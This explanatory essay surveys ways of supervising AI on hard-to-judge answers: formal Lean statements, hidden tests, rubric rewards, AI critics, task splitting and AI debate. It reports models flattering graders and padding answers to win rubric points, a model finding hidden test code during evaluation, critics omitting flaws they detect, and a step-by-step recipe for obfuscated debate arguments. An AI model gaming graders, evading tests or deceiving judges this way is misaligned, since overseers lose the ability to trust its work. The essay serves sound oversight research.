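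Buzzard's post on Xena contains the closest thing to a measured failure rate for current models. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard considers that impressive.

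The 13% figure is too high as an estimate of how often the model mistranslates. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it released some unfinished formalizations. But the figure leaves out subtler mismatches, and nobody had yet checked the whole collection for those.

People make these mistakes as well. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used set of 488 competition problems, each with an informal and a formal version, and found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems.

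Reading the statement helps a lot if the reader is competent. Suppose 13% of statements don't match the request, and an expert approves 95% of the matching ones and 10% of the others. By the formula for what an approval is worth, fewer than 2% of the statements she approves will fail to match the request. She would need to be far better than that at reading proofs to get the same assurance from 13 million lines of code.

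Some statements are long, though. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib didn't yet contain. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, a kind of algebraic structure. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

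He thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem false. That reasoning works because mathematicians already believed the theorem. With a new result, a wrong definition might be the only reason it could be proved.

Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, published on December 2, 2026, was much easier to audit. The paper is only five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a formal statement that said "Banach" instead of "Hilbert" would have been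 provable but not new.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition back to Mathlib and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors ran three separate checkers, which all accepted the proof. They also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof. A supervisor can test any specification the same way, by changing it so that the answer should fail.

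It also matters who writes the statement. Axiom's tool takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and then looks for a proof, while a separate program checks each step (Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). This is convenient, but an AI that translates its own problem can make it easier, by accident or on purpose. It is safer to settle the statement before the AI starts the proof and not let the AI change it afterwards.

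### Tests and outcomes

Few requests are theorems, but many have answers that a user can test on examples. If a program gives the wrong result on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that it passes *k* randomly chosen tests is

P(passes every test) = (1 − *q*)^*k*.

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 71% chance of passing 34 such tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. The tests have to resemble real use, and even 300 will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million inputs.

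The AI must not see the tests, or it can write a program that works only on those cases. Hiding the tests on the same machine may not be enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden source code during its evaluation. Repeated attempts also leak information and give bad programs more chances to pass. If each of 20 bad programs independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A supervisor who lets the AI keep trying should hold back a second set of tests and use it once.

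Where nobody knows the right result in advance, a user may be able to wait for an outcome. Instead of asking whether to open a second shop, she can ask how likely it is to cover its costs within 18 months. She can then score the forecast by

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. This rule rewards honesty. If the AI believes the chance is *b* and reports *r*, it expects a score of *b*(*r* − 1)² + (1 − *b*)*r*², which is lowest when *r* = *b*. One forecast shows very little, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five, but a hundred forecasts show quite a lot.

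Checking answers against outcomes has two further problems. If she doesn't open the shop, she never learns whether the forecast was right. And if she tells an AI agent to make the shop profitable, it may do so by selling goods that customers return the following year. An AI making a forecast only has to predict the shop's profit, but an agent that can change the profit has a reason to do so in ways she would dislike.

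### Rubrics and how models game them

For a medical question there may be no test, but a doctor can still list what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses such lists for 5,000 health conversations, with over 48,000 criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, a model decides which ones an answer meets, and

score = (sum of the points for criteria met) / (all the positive points available).

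Suppose an answer earns 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking when the pain began, and loses 4 for recommending a dose without asking about other medicines. An answer that recommends the ambulance and the dose but asks neither question scores (5 − 4)/8, or 12.5%.

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues from Scale AI compared this with having a model give each answer a single overall rating. Training on rubrics improved HealthBench results by up to about 30% in relative terms. Scoring each criterion separately gives the model being trained more information than an overall rating does, and makes the grader somewhat less likely to be swayed by style.

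The models still found ways to please the grader. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, saw models learn to open with compliments on the user's question and to praise their own answers. The researchers added a rubric that penalized these tricks, but they could do so only after noticing them. A model could also pad its answers. If a rubric gives points for mentioning a blood clot in the lungs, an answer can earn them by listing the clot nineteenth among twenty possible causes.

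Training also amplifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers that each fail the same ten criteria, and the grader wrongly gives credit for 5% of those failures. On average, an answer gets credit for half a criterion it didn't meet. But there is a 76% chance that at least one of the 16 gets credit for two or more, and training will reinforce that answer. Developers should therefore check a trained model with criteria and graders that they didn't use in training.

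### Asking what the user meant

Many requests are too vague to restate precisely until the user says more. When the treasurer's accounts were $4,000 out, the agent could have avoided the first kind of failure by asking whether she wanted the totals to match or wanted to know where the money went.

A question is worth asking if

(chance of misreading her) × (cost of acting on the misreading) > (cost of answering).

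If an AI has a 10% chance of misreading a request and wasting an hour of a user's time, the expected loss is six minutes, so a question that takes her one minute is worth asking. When the answer is hard to judge, she may not notice the misreading at all, which makes it much more harmful and justifies more questions.

Ordinary training can discourage a model from asking questions, because raters who compare single responses may prefer one that looks complete. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead simulated how a conversation would continue after each possible response and rewarded the model for responses that led to a good result later. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This is better evidence that people will put up with useful questions than that the answers were right, since users can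 be satisfied with a wrong answer.

The best questions ask the user about a concrete case. Someone who can't read Lean can still answer "Should 0³ + 0³ = 0³ count as a counterexample?", and a shop owner who can't read code can say what should happen when two customers have the same name. If the AI finds a case that two specifications of the request treat differently, the user can choose between them without fully understanding either. But the user should be wary if the AI's questions keep steering them towards a version that is easier to satisfy.

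### What resists specification

Even in mathematics, a correct proof may not be what people wanted. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that a group of mathematicians was already formalizing. The group found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and did the formalization properly, still with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues explain that nobody seriously doubted these theorems. Mathematicians wanted definitions they could build on and a better understanding of the subject, which a proof checker doesn't test for.

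Research judgment is even harder to restate in a form that can be checked. A checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. A panel of experts could write a rubric for promising research directions, but it would reflect what they already believed, including any mistakes they shared.

A company can restate parts of a strategic question so that the answers can be checked. If it is deciding whether to enter the German market, it can ask for a list of the permits it needs, a forecast of first-year sales and a spreadsheet whose formulas a program can test. It still has to weigh these against each other and against other uses of the money, and it will never see how the rejected plan would have gone. It may also give too much weight to the parts it can check, for example by trusting a report because its spreadsheet is flawless, even though the report rests on a bad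 guess about what a competitor will do.

Personal advice raises a different problem, because the user may not yet know what she wants. Someone who asks whether to leave her job to look after her father could specify a budget and a distance from his home, and an AI could satisfy both. But she may mainly want help working out how much each of these matters to her, which she can't specify in advance.

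## Giving evaluators AI critics and smaller questions

When no specification captures what the user wants, a person has to judge the answer. An AI can help her by acting as a critic, listing flaws for her to check, or by answering smaller questions so that she can combine the answers into a verdict. Both methods depend on some checks being easier than the original judgment. For example, Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, notes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a model points to a line and an input that triggers the bug, a programmer can confirm it fairly easily.

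### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of articles and stories. People who saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws.

Some of the extra flaws could have been false criticisms that people believed. To check, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw they had deliberately hidden well. Critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that people found from 27% to 45%, which still left more than half undetected. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help added criticisms without making them much less valid. The task was fairly easy for people, who needed about ten minutes at most. Most of the extra flaws they found were minor.

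In 2024 OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. A contractor edits a program to insert a subtle bug and writes a description of it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models write several critiques of the program. The contractor ranks three of them together with the original description of the bug.
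3. Developers use the rankings to train the critic with RLHF.
4. When someone uses the critic, it writes 28 candidate critiques, and a program picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *c* × (number of passages criticized).

Step 1 matters because contractors may be unable to tell a sound critique from a convincing false one, just as with answers. When a bug has been planted, the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on those programs did much worse.

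CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, the programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained with CriticGPT's help would write better code.

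They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference comes from the critic having selected the answers in the first group. That selection is useful, but it means the critiques didn't necessarily make people four times as good at spotting flaws in the same answers.

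More recent work trains critics to tell good answers from bad ones and to give feedback that leads to a better revision. *Critique-RL* (2025) and *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) each found that training for both abilities works better than training for either alone.

When nobody can check the answer, the developer needs another way to reward the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three options, in which an AI judge scores the critique by itself, the improvement from the first answer to the revision, or the whole exchange. A critic trained on the judge's scores could learn to suggest changes that only make an answer look better to the judge.

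### Real flaws and invented ones

Critics that report more problems find more real flaws but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing *c* in the formula above. They didn't know which value of *c* would be best for training, but a supervisor can estimate how much of a burden extra criticism is for her.

Suppose 30 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A cautious critic makes 30 comments, 18 of which identify real bugs. A thorough critic makes 180 comments and identifies 27 bugs. If each comment takes five minutes to check, using the thorough critic takes an extra 12.5 hours and finds nine more bugs, or about 83 minutes per extra bug. Whether that time is well spent depends on the harm a bug could do, which might range from misplacing a button to exposing customers' bank details.

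This assumes the reviewer keeps checking carefully. If the 180 comments tire her and she ignores half of them at random, she will catch only 13 or 14 bugs, fewer than with the cautious critic. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described this happening: "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues".

People can filter out some of the problems that AI critics invent. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as complete as the model's own, with fewer invented problems and fewer trivial complaints. More elaborate prompts are a less reliable remedy. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that they can make a model more likely to criticize correct code.

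### Flaws a model recognizes but doesn't report

A model acting as a critic can also leave out a flaw that it is able to detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers and comparing ways of choosing between them. One way was to keep the answer the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. Another was to have the model critique each answer, have people judge how serious the criticisms were, and keep the answer with the less serious ones. If the first way picks better answers, the model can recognize problems that its critiques don't convey.

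On summaries, the first way did work better than critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Among the artificial tasks, the first way also worked better on logic puzzles, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension.

A model can show this gap without hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the style of a person who often wrote poor summaries, and so predict a flaw without identifying it. It may also be unable to put a problem into words. In either case, a supervisor can ask for the probability of a serious flaw as well as a critique. If the model gives a probability of 80% but lists only a typo, she should have someone look further.

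### AI code review in 2025 and 2026

Programmers now use AI critics in everyday work, not just in experiments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviewed every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The model did much better when it could see the whole codebase and not just the change. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI chose to reduce false alarms rather than try to catch every bug, and developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments.

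These figures suggest that the comments were often useful. They don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, because developers can't react to comments it never made.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) suggests what AI reviewers miss in changes to instruction files, which tell AI agents how to work on a software project. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and experts had validated, then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full repository. The best one raised 3.9% of these concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%. In ordinary reviews, AI reviewers commented more often on formatting, while people more often pointed out that something was missing.

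This benchmark gives an AI reviewer no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised, so a low score doesn't mean that its comments were wrong. People may also have known things about the project that weren't written down. But the result should worry a supervisor who treats AI review as a replacement for human review, because whether a project needs a particular rule is a fuzzy question, and the AI reviewers rarely raised what people thought important.

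Even in ordinary code, critics seem to do best on familiar mistakes. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. On bugs that required specialist knowledge, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function calculated intermediate rates by the wrong method. In all five reviews, the AI objected to a sorting assumption instead and declared the implementation correct. With only five bugs per experiment, the percentages mean little, but the example shows why five reviews by one model shouldn't count as five independent opinions.

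The roughly 1,200 people surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) ranked it most helpful for code authors to run an AI review before asking a person to look. This removes routine mistakes early and still leaves a human review.

### When help makes evaluators worse

An evaluator relies too much on an AI if, when the AI is wrong, she does worse with its help than without it. She relies too little if she stays wrong when the AI is right. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explained that overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, because a large gain where the AI is right can outweigh a loss where it is wrong.

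*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested combining AI and human fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people recruited online. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

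The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output for these uncertain sentences. When the AI was right, seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to about 86%. When it was wrong, the same material made them significantly less accurate than people without help. Overall, there was no clear gain.

The effect of any such help on accuracy is

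change in accuracy = *sG* − (1 − *s*)*L*,

where *s* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *G* is the gain in those cases and *L* is the loss in the others. Suppose *G* is 15 percentage points and *L* is 22. If the AI is right 90% of the time, its help adds about 11 points. At 60% the gain and loss nearly cancel, and at 40% people lose about 7 points. A supervisor who tests a critic on easy requests may therefore adopt one that does harm on the hard ones.

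Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. When several people judged each of the 280 sentences with this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some participants had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of that gain. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so the benefit of dividing the work looks somewhat larger than it would on new sentences.

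In a later round, people with more practice did much better unaided, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. The right kind of help depends on the evaluator as well as the AI, so a supervisor needs to retest the help as people gain experience.

When an AI critic names a flaw, it gives the evaluator something closer to a verdict than to evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that an evaluator who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. It is probably safer if the evaluator records her own verdict before seeing the critique, and if the critic shows her something she can check, such as a quotation or a failing test.

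Even experts don't always check an AI reviewer's claims themselves. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, which they thought human reviewers wouldn't do. One scientist verified some of the AI's claims by asking Claude Code, another AI, and a second wrote "I didn't examine their code". It is still unclear how often people skip such checks in code review, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of this.

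### Splitting a request into smaller questions

Suppose a city asks an AI which of two designs for its public transit system is better. Nobody can judge the answer at a glance, and the city would have to wait about ten years to see the results. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use this example to explain iterated amplification:

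1. A planner splits the question into parts, such as which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the current model answer the parts. The question about cost can be split again into construction, maintenance and disruption.
3. The planner combines the answers into an overall recommendation.
4. Developers train the model to predict this recommendation directly from the original question.
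5. They repeat the process with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, and the planner can answer only simple questions, such as how many stops each design has. The model learns to answer those, so she can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes five levels deep, one answer from the final model replaces work on 3⁵, or 243, small questions.

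No separate score defines a good transit system. The planner shows what she wants when she combines the answers, for example by giving more weight to poor neighborhoods than to average speed. If the model also combined the answers, it could change the goal even if it got every fact right.

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, also uses AI help to train a stronger AI, but the planner only has to rate the results:

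1. Developers train an assistant with ordinary RLHF on tasks that people can judge, such as summarizing passenger data or checking the sums in a budget.
2. A second model proposes transit designs. The planner rates them with the assistant's help, and developers train the second model on her ratings.
3. The second model then helps her rate a third, which might plan transport for a whole region.

CriticGPT was an early version of the assistant in step 1. The second model can produce a design that the planner would never have thought of, because she doesn't have to build the answer from parts. But her checks have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether wheelchair users can reach the platforms, training doesn't reward the model for making sure they can. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list of checks and another look for omissions.

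The assistant also has to be trustworthy at each level. Leike pointed out in his 2023 talk that a model might recognize that a task is too advanced for the current level of supervision and behave in ways its supervisors did not intend.

There is much less evidence for these methods than for critics. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five computational puzzles. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, then where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The model learned nearly as well as one trained on the correct answers. But a program split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

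### How errors build up

If the comparison of the two designs depends on 20 subquestions and the model answers each correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 answers are right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

So nearly half of such comparisons will contain at least one mistake. The table shows how quickly the chance of a fully correct set of answers falls.

| Subquestions | Each right 97% of the time | Each right 99% of the time | Each right 99.5% of the time |
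| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% | 90% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% | 61% |

How much this matters depends on the request. One false step can ruin a proof, but a wrong estimate of one bus route's running costs may not change which design is better. If each mistake has a 10% chance of reversing the conclusion, and a second reversal doesn't undo the first, 20 answers at 97% accuracy still give the right conclusion about 94% of the time. The planner should find out which answers the conclusion depends on and spend her time checking those.

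Critics can help with the rest. If the planner and a critic find and correct 80% of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones, accuracy on each subquestion rises from 97% to 99.4%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises from 54% to 89%. Asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer instead would raise that chance to about 95%, but only if the mistakes were independent. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, as the five identical misses in the code-review experiment suggest.

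In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow from one level to the next or whether training could reduce them, for example by having several assistants look for each other's mistakes.

### Questions that don't split

Splitting a question into smaller ones works when the parts can be judged separately. Two changes to a program can each be harmless alone but together let a stranger read private files. A tram line and a new bus route can each look worthwhile even though they would compete for the same passengers. An evaluator who looks only at the parts will miss both problems unless somebody thinks to ask about the combination.

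Some questions also break down into smaller questions that depend on the original one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions that require predictions about the effects of climate change. The planner could face the same problem, because the number of passengers depends on where people will live, which depends on which lines the city builds. She can avoid this circularity by assuming a population for each district, but then someone has to judge that assumption.

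In other cases, nobody knows which smaller questions to ask. A planner can ask about a transit system's cost and speed because people have compared transit systems before. But if the best argument for a design uses a concept she doesn't know, she won't know to ask about it. The AI would have to propose the smaller questions, and she would have to judge whether the list was complete.

Even a good split can leave questions that call for judgment, such as how much ten minutes of a commuter's time is worth, or how much the city can learn from a tram system in another country. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can judge each subquestion correctly, but experts may disagree about some subquestions in fuzzy research tasks. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that holds for the research they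 are concerned with. Combining the answers is also difficult, because they are uncertain and may share the same mistakes.

### Choosing a method

The main consideration is what the evaluator can do with help. These suggestions follow from the evidence above, but nobody seems to have compared the methods directly on a wide range of requests.

| What makes the answer hard to judge | What to try | How it can fail |
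| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw could be anywhere, but she would recognize it if someone pointed it out | A critic | She accepts invented flaws, or takes the critic's silence as approval |
| The answer is too long, but she can judge each part | Splitting | Every part passes, but the parts don't fit together |
| Even the parts can hide mistakes | Splitting, with a critic for each part and one for the whole | The models share a blind spot, or she runs out of time |
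| She can't tell a valid criticism from an invalid one | An expert, or another method, such as a debate between two AIs | More critiques make her more confident without making her more accurate |

It is easy to trust an answer too much because an AI critic didn't object to it. If only 30 of 100 answers are right, and a critic objects to 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, it will raise no objection to 24 right answers and 21 wrong ones. An answer the critic doesn't object to is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

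The equivalent mistake with splitting is to judge the whole by how many parts pass. If a report on the transit designs passes 19 of 20 checks but fails the one on whether the tunnel would flood, its 95% score doesn't justify building the tunnel. A supervisor can test whether a split misses problems like the competing tram and bus by planting a contradiction between two parts that are each sound on their own and seeing whether anyone notices.

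## Having two AIs argue before a human judge

A critic helps an evaluator only if she can tell a valid criticism from an invalid one. If she can't, the AI that wrote the answer could reply to the criticism, the critic could respond, and so on until the disagreement comes down to something she can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game for training AIs:

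1. Two AIs see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The same model can play both sides, so it improves by competing with a copy of itself.

Suppose a tenant asks whether her 60-page lease lets her leave early. One AI quotes clause 12, which allows it with two months' notice. The other quotes clause 31, which suspends clause 12 during the first year. The tenant can decide by reading two clauses and checking when she moved in. With only the first AI's answer, she would have had to find clause 31 herself.

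The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw. But some one-sentence lies take ten pages to refute, and a judge may stop reading before the end. Training also rewards debaters for winning, so it favors honest arguments only if they win more often.

Irving and colleagues first tried debate without language. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two AIs chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

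### Finding one wrong step in a thousand

Debate can save the judge a lot of checking. Suppose a charity made 1,000 transactions last year, and two AIs disagree about its closing balance. The judge doesn't have time to go through all the accounts, so she asks each AI for the balance after transaction 500. If they agree on that figure, the disagreement arose later, and she asks about transaction 750. If they don't, it arose earlier, and she asks about transaction 250.

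Each exchange halves the disputed range, so ten exchanges narrow 1,000 transactions to one (a million would take twenty). The AIs then agree on the balance before that transaction but disagree on the balance after it, and the judge can look at the receipt to see which AI is wrong.

Her own mistakes also matter less. If she misreads 2% of receipts, she would make about 20 mistakes checking all 1,000. In the debate she reads only one, so she has a 2% chance of picking the wrong side.

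This works because a running balance has a definite value at every point and the honest AI can calculate it. The judge must also be able to understand the disputed step on its own, which can be difficult when the argument is in ordinary language. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

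### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with direct judging mathematically. They treated the judge as a computer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle the questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two perfect players debate, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger.

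Debate can help a judge settle a question the judge could not answer alone. Suppose a board game lasts 40 moves, with ten options at each move, and someone asks whether the first player can force a win. There are 10⁴⁰ possible games, far too many to check. But two AIs can debate the question by playing one game, with the AI that answered "yes" going first. If both play perfectly, the winner has given the right answer, and the judge needs to know only the rules.

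If the players are good but not perfect, the result shows who played better, which may be unrelated to the right answer. The theorem therefore depends heavily on perfect play, which in general requires unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and a question with a definite answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether debate works in practice depends on facts about people and the tasks.

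*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power. In its version of the game, the AI arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even if it has limited time. Zhang and colleagues explain that the result applies where the task can be written as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgment. The charity's accounts fit that description, but many expert arguments don't, because the expert reached her conclusion partly by intuition and never had a step-by-step procedure to write down.

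### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AIs. In the experiments Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020), debaters argued about physics problems before judges who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules each time.

Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and picked one claim to examine further. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the researchers' remedy was to save a copy of the AI when it made a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

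The researchers also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the honest debater loses 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one loses 0.18.

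They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it supports your answer.
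4. Repeat many times.

If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but the honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can reply that an opponent with a real objection could point to it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove isn't prime, although nobody has published its factors. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. If she could always tell which, she could find a factor by repeated halving, like the judge with the charity's accounts, but finding one is believed to be extremely hard. The halving method fails here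 because nobody knows which half to look in.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the two sides' arguments look so different. They were more worried by the physics debates, where a judge couldn't easily tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. In each of two examples, the honest debater had written out less than half of the argument and had already made about 30 claims. A judge who distrusts every long argument will therefore reject many correct ones.

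They concluded that a judge can safely rely on an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. Suppose she checks 50 of an argument's 1,000 steps at random. If a single wrong step ruins the argument, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, and exactly 100 are, she has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. A long proof is usually the first kind of argument, while a historian's case for a date, supported by many independent documents, is the second.

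This greatly reduces what debate can do. With realistic debaters, debate verifies little beyond what the AIs could have written out in full for another AI to check step by step. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that there was still no good solution. He also thinks the problem can affect any method in which AIs help supervise stronger AIs, including amplification.

### Prover-estimator debate

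The most developed reply comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They give the two AIs different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

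The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover presents 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. To save it, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong. It can't do this reliably, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

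Now suppose all 1,000 steps are right. The estimator can still give each step the same 99.9% probability, which brings the conclusion's probability down to 37%. An honest prover would have to win an argument over whether a step's probability is 99.9% or 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion's probability much. Under that assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent.

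The proof therefore covers arguments like the historian's better than arguments like the mathematician's. Nobody has shown that important questions generally have stable arguments, or that an AI could find them. One reader, though impressed by the formal result, thought it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The result also assumes the final human verdicts are correct, so a judge's systematic mistakes carry over into the outcome.

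### Experiments with stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people written arguments for two competing answers to a question about a passage. People did about as well without the arguments as with them, and a second round of counterarguments didn't help. The first encouraging results with real debates came later, also from reading comprehension.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the set-up by hiding the passage from the judge. Human debaters could read a short story, but the judge could see only the quotations they showed her. Judges gave the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter.

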